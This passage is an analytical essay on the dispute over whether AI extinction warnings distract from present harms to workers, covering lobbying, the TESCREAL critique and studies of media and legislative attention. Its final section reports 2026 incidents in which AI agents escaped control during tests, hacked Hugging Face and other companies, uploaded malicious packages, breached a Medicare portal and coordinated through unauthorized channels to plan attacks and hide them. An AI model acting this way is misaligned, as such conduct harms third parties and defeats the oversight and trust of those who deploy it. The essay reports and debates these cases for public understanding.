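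### Regulatory capture and the lobbying record

On October 1, 2026, Gebru accused the AI industry of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Two days earlier, President Trump and leading technology executives had signed voluntary safety standards for AI. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai among those at the White House. Gebru said that such leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Her remarks appear in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026).

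People who want less regulation of AI had also been making the charge of regulatory capture for years. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible, warned that the rules AI companies were asking for could create "a cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*). Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering," according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

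Andreessen and Sacks expect companies to ask for strict rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow, whereas Gebru expects them to ask for rules weak enough to ignore. The two theories predict opposite lobbying, so they can be checked against what companies lobby for.

The best test is California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the extinction statement and told the Senate in 2023 that a federal agency should license powerful models. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk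 supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

California passed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to undergo outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. New York followed with a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Branch (2025), testifying to Congress for the consumer group Public Citizen, described pressure on lawmakers to override state AI laws and grant developers broad immunity. Trump signed an order against state AI laws that December. Brockman and Andreessen's firm had already helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state regulation. When the White House left the industry to police its own safety in 2026,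 founders and investors at a San Francisco technology festival were delighted, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026).

Most of the large companies wanted weak rules or none, which supports Gebru's theory over Andreessen's, though Anthropic is a partial exception. The record does not support the idea that talk of extinction gets companies what they want. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had organized the extinction statement, co-sponsored Senate Bill 1047. People worried about extinction wrote a bill with binding rules, and companies whose leaders had signed the statement helped defeat it. A voluntary standard also doesn't remove anyone's liability by itself. Legislators or judges would still have to grant protection from lawsuits, and companies can seek that immunity "under the banner of 'innovation',"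 in Branch's phrase, without mentioning extinction.

In November, Gebru widened the charge, telling Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* that the "coded message" of tech billionaires is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had amplified this message because they wanted defense contracts and were preparing to go public, but then said they were using it as an excuse not to go public. Her account of their motives explains little, since it fits both going public and staying private. Her point about "the good guys" is better, because it shows how even a sincere fear of AI can give a company a reason to build it first.

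Gebru also told Duran that she had asked Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI and not climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Musk said this before ChatGPT existed and has kept saying it for a decade, so he seems more likely to believe it than to be using it to sell a product, though he may be mistaken or self-important.

### The seven parts of TESCREAL

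Gebru and Émile P. Torres have a theory about where such beliefs come from. They coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the magazine Truthdig, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Their paper on it came out in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The letters stand for seven movements, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* lists in this order:

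- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including aging.
- Extropianism is a libertarian form of transhumanism that took shape in California in the late 1980s and prized limitless growth and self-improvement.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that machines smarter than people will set off change too fast to foresee (the "singularity"), and the wish to bring this about safely.
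- Cosmism, in the modern form Gebru and Torres have in mind, holds that people will merge with machines and spread through the universe.
- Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong, whose members try to reason with fewer errors and often worry about AI.
- Effective altruism is the attempt to find out, with evidence and calculation, how to do the most good with one's money or time.
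- Longtermism gives priority to the far future.

Gebru and Torres group these movements together partly because they grew out of one another and share members and donors. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make existential risk an academic subject, wrote on an extropian mailing list in the 1990s, co-founded a transhumanist association and later influenced longtermism. Many people in these movements also imagine a similar future, in which technology produces beings superior to us and endless abundance. AGI is supposed to deliver that future, or to end humanity if it goes wrong. Gebru and Torres argue that this is why the same circles produced both the companies building AGI and the people most afraid of it.

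### From eugenics to AGI

The paper's most disputed argument is that transhumanism descends from eugenics. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so, in many places through forced sterilization. Julian Huxley, a prominent British eugenicist, popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Later transhumanists replaced control over who has children with genetic engineering and other technology that individuals could choose for themselves. Gebru and Torres think the aim is still to improve the human stock, and they see AGI as the latest means of doing so.

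Gebru and Torres base their case on current attitudes as well as ancestry. They write that the racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI." The best-known example is a 1996 email in which Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologized for it in 2023. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, such attitudes lead to systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while their builders use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

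Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), objected that Gebru and Torres treat rival philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), argued that the seven positions contradict one another and that the acronym erases a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. Brennan was writing in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, and Hughes is a transhumanist. These ties are a reason to check their arguments, just as stock options are a reason to check the arguments of a chief executive who warns of extinction.

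Their first objection is largely right. An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets need not have any opinion about space colonies, and plenty of rationalists want AGI research stopped, while many extropians wanted technology to speed up. In partial reply, Torres compared effective altruists with "effective accelerationists," who want AI built as fast as possible, and wrote that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." That may be true, but lawmakers have to decide what to do about AI next year, and the two groups disagree sharply about that. The paper also makes a narrower claim than its critics sometimes suggest. Globaia, which built a simplified guide to it, notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Gebru and Torres are describing what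 drives the race to AGI, and their account has considerable merit as a history of how OpenAI and its rivals began.

An idea's origins are a poor guide to whether it is true or harmful. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics," also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers use every day to look for racial bias in software. Evidence could, however, support the claim about attitudes that survive today, but one philosopher's email is thin evidence for a whole industry. The harms also have a simpler explanation. A company that wants cheap labels will pay data workers in Nairobi as little as it can, whatever its founders believe about posthumans.

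The paper's practical advice rests on ordinary engineering reasoning and does not depend on the history. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols" and to stop trying to build a system that is supposed to know everything. If a program transcribes medical dictation, for example, its developers can list the words it must not get wrong and test them before any patient depends on it, but nobody can write such a list for a system that will do whatever its users ask. Some people who fear extinction want much the same thing. Max Tegmark, whose institute published the pause letter, has argued for building controllable tools instead of AGI.

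Giving an AI system a defined task, however, is not enough to protect workers. The app that scores Amazon's delivery drivers has a narrow task, and Amazon could test it thoroughly for accuracy, but drivers would still have to do the unpaid homework.

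## Does talk of extinction draw attention from worker harms?

Talk of extinction could crowd out concern for workers in at least four places: public opinion, news coverage, lawmakers' schedules and research budgets. In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, objected that people who rank hypothetical harms above existing ones shift both money and lawmakers' attention. But a shift in one place need not mean a shift in the others. For example, voters could care about warehouse quotas as much as ever while a committee spends its only AI hearing of the year on superintelligence.

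Labor's share of AI coverage can also fall while the number of labor stories rises. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about AI one year, 20 of them about labor. The next year, when extinction becomes a big topic, they publish 300, 45 of them about labor. Labor's share has fallen from 20 to 15 percent, but the number of labor stories has more than doubled. The number matters more to a data worker who wants readers to hear about her job at all, while the share matters more where space is fixed, as on a front page or in a committee's calendar. Neither figure shows whether the extinction stories increased or reduced labor coverage, because without them newspapers might have published 60 labor stories that year, or only 25.

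### The headline experiments

The most direct test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they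 would matter if they happened. The third experiment included all three questions.

The extinction headlines did alarm people. They raised ratings of AI's capability of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim held for individual readers, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of present harms. These are the effects Hoes and Gilardi found, compared with the control group:

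| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
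| Impact if they happen | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact if they happen | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look true by chance. Only one of the seven effects is negative. That effect is the article's best evidence for distraction, but the third experiment, which was larger and asked every participant about every kind of risk, did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

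The title of the article is still a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which does not show that there is none. Their participants could rate every danger highly, whereas an editor or a lawmaker often has to choose among them. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following three years of news about superintelligence. The present harms that worried people most included job losses, bias and misinformation. The article does not cover data workers' pay or algorithmic management, so talk of extinction could affect concern about those differently.

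The experiments did not study lawmakers or funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see software as human, also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Hoes does not seem to have wanted to help people who fear extinction. In announcing the results, she called their concern "sci-fi doom." *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* expresses annoyance at that phrase, and it goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. But its general idea, that someone who becomes alarmed about one danger from AI may take the others more seriously, is plausible and fits the small rise in the first experiment.

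Talk of extinction may also be poor at mobilizing the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab asked 3,467 British adults how willing they were to act after reading about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100. It also reports that PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk from AI, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London that February. A message that moves so few people to act is unlikely to draw many away from union meetings, though it could still take up ministers' time.

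### After the warnings of 2023

The pause letter and the extinction statement offer a rougher test, because attention to present harms should have suffered afterward if the distraction claim is right. An AI governance researcher went looking for such a drop in late 2023 and mostly did not find one. The researcher admitted to being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. The evidence was nevertheless of a kind that either side could check:

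- President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress had introduced a bipartisan bill on workers' rights in July.
- In a statistical model of Google searches, interest in existential risk went with more interest in Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and less interest in copyright. For most other topics the model showed no clear effect.
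- Several critics, including Whittaker and Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before.
- The Ford Foundation, which had given DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021, gave it $1.1 million over two years in August 2023.

At the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, by contrast, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international and domestic bodies were better placed to deal with problems like bias and automation. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies do their part, but it can also leave such problems off the agenda at the meeting that prime ministers attend.

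All of this evidence is weak, as the researcher acknowledged. Foundations take months to decide on grants, and the search topics included neither data work nor algorithmic management. AI as a whole was also booming, which could equally explain why Bender gained followers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same objection to critics who blame extinction talk for hype and investment, arguing that ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then caused more worry about extinction.

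News coverage gives little support to the idea that extinction dominates discussion of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 7.24 percent of an international sample of articles about AI, and societal risks in 50.6 percent. A later comparison across countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), also found that the press emphasized socioeconomic and environmental risks. But these categories are too broad to show how many articles were about workers. Extinction could also have dominated the front pages for a few weeks despite its low overall share.

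### Parliaments and state legislatures

Chueri and Törnberg (2026) provide better evidence on lawmakers in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, and the share of those connected to work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches about AI and work therefore roughly tripled, from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent of all speeches. This increase came in the years after the most famous extinction warnings. Governments adopted the International Labour Organization's treaty on platform work in June 2026.

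Speeches about AI and work don't always discuss harm to workers. Of the proposed responses Chueri and Törnberg counted, 55.2 percent were about encouraging AI and investing in it, 21.8 percent were about regulating or restricting it, and 2.3 percent were about compensating workers who lose out. Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity, while about nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described it as a threat.

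Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, so they cannot rule out that labor would have gained even more attention without them. But economic growth stands out in their figures as the topic competing with labor. A legislator who wants to limit the tracking of warehouse staff has to persuade colleagues who think AI will make the country richer, and most of those colleagues are not talking about extinction.

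In the United States, state legislatures have paid more attention to discrimination than to catastrophe. *Regulating AI* (2026) found that 61 percent of reports by state AI committees raised discrimination and toxic content, and 44 percent raised misinformation. Only 13 percent mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. That category is wider than extinction, so at most 13 percent discussed extinction itself.

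### Research papers

The study that comes closest to finding crowding out looks at research papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the total, while papers on AI ethics rose from 318 to 1,213. Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics and drawn political attention away from harms people suffer now.

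The counts support only part of that. Ethics papers increased in number and rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent of all accepted papers. At the large technical conferences, though, their share fell to 4.2 percent in 2025, while the share of safety papers reached 6.4 percent. This matters because the people who build AI systems attend those conferences. If safety continues to grow there, young engineers may hear a lot about making models refuse dangerous requests but very little about the people who labeled examples of them.

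"Safety" in these figures does not mean extinction, either. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about how models work inside, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave as intended. A company needs this work to sell a dependable chatbot. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with scheming by AI systems, methods of controlling them, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Silva did find a difference in outlook, with 11 percent of the safety abstracts mentioning any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of the ethics abstracts.

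Workers were a minor subject within AI ethics itself. Labor and data work were the main topic of 58 out of 4,226 ethics papers over the six years, while privacy was the main topic of 949. Extinction talk is unlikely to explain that gap, since the other 4,168 papers were also about present harms, just different ones. The count of 58 probably understates the research on labor, because sociologists and lawyers who study work often publish elsewhere. Still, a labor organizer who wants more attention from AI researchers might do better to start with the ethicists.

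### The dispute of September 2026

Most of these measurements predate the largest burst of extinction talk so far. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives." According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

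According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Within days, Altman, Amodei and Musk called for AI development to slow down.

On September 14, writers in two left-leaning publications drew opposite conclusions from this. In The Intercept, Lennard argued that warnings of extinction offer a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with the damage AI is already known to do. She thought it pointless to speculate whether the executives believed their own warnings. This makes her argument stronger than the usual one that the warnings are marketing, because warnings can distract people just as well when they are sincere.

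Lennard found the timing suspicious because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. She also mentioned that AI stocks had fallen in the days after the warnings. But the opposition to data centers and classroom AI had grown during three years of prominent extinction talk, which weakens the claim that such talk distracts people. The opposition had not obviously faded by November, when Duran introduced his interview with Gebru by writing that midterm voters had dealt Silicon Valley "a crushing blow." One commentator's reading of an election is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the public was distracted.

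Futrelle (2026) took the other side in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation. He thought recent incidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were reason to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively." He saw fear of losing control of AI as an argument against the companies. Unions could use that argument too. A law that lets inspectors into a laboratory to look for dangerous systems could also let them ask how the laboratory's contractors treat data workers, though lawmakers might not write it that way.

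In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, suggests how distraction might work. It argues that other industries respond to complaints by asking for more evidence of harm, whereas AI executives point to a much larger harm in the future. It adds that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. But if businesses normally gain by making their products sound safe, an industry that does the opposite may have found a clever strategy, or some of its leaders may be frightened.

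Gebru returned to the distraction claim in a WIRED interview that month, where the example of a neglected harm was autonomous weapons. Lennard emphasized data centers and weapons. By 2026, then, harms to data workers had to compete for attention even with the other harms that critics of extinction talk wanted to put first.

### Rogue agents and the bridge comparison

In the interview, Gebru compared AI to a bridge. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today's harms* (2026) summarizes her point as "responsibility stays human." When a bridge collapses, investigators ask who designed it, who approved it and who skipped the inspections, rather than attributing goals to the bridge.

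This comparison works well for the harms that workers report. Meta told a Kenyan court that it did not employ the moderators who watched beheadings in their work for the company, and a delivery driver with a low score may hear only that the app produced the score. In both cases a company made the decisions, and the comparison directs attention back to that company.

The cases that alarmed Futrelle are harder. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Outside researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents had set up their own message boards without permission and used them to plan the attack and how to cover it up. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems,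 a widely used code library, and called their actions there "benign." Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages.

Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable."

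Gebru said in October that technology leaders should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" instead of superintelligent ones, in a remark Democracy Now! published after she won a 2026 Right Livelihood Award. An agent that breaks into a health portal is certainly faulty, but AI systems in 2026 were also solving problems that had defeated experts for decades. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems only recombine text. A system can be both brilliant and unreliable, and if it has network access, the combination is more worrying than either quality alone.

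None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction. A proof gives a system no power over anyone, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Her estimate and Hubinger's 10 percent are informed judgments rather than measurements. But the incidents do show that several leading companies lost control of their agents, which makes it difficult to dismiss the risk of extinction as fantasy.

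The bridge comparison is useful for deciding who is to blame. OpenAI chose to run the tests, and people there were responsible for containing the agents and for telling the Australian government. The comparison is less useful to the engineers who have to prevent the next escape. Builders can calculate the load a bridge will bear and leave it standing, because a bridge does not look for a way around its inspectors. Engineers who test agents have to predict what the agents will do when a barrier keeps them from their goal, a problem that people who fear extinction have been writing about for years.

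Liability, Gebru's preferred remedy, would help with that problem even if she is right that the extinction risk is overblown. A company that expected to pay for every break-in would have a strong reason to build better barriers before testing its agents. But companies pay only after harm has occurred, so liability offers little protection against an accident that kills everyone who could sue.
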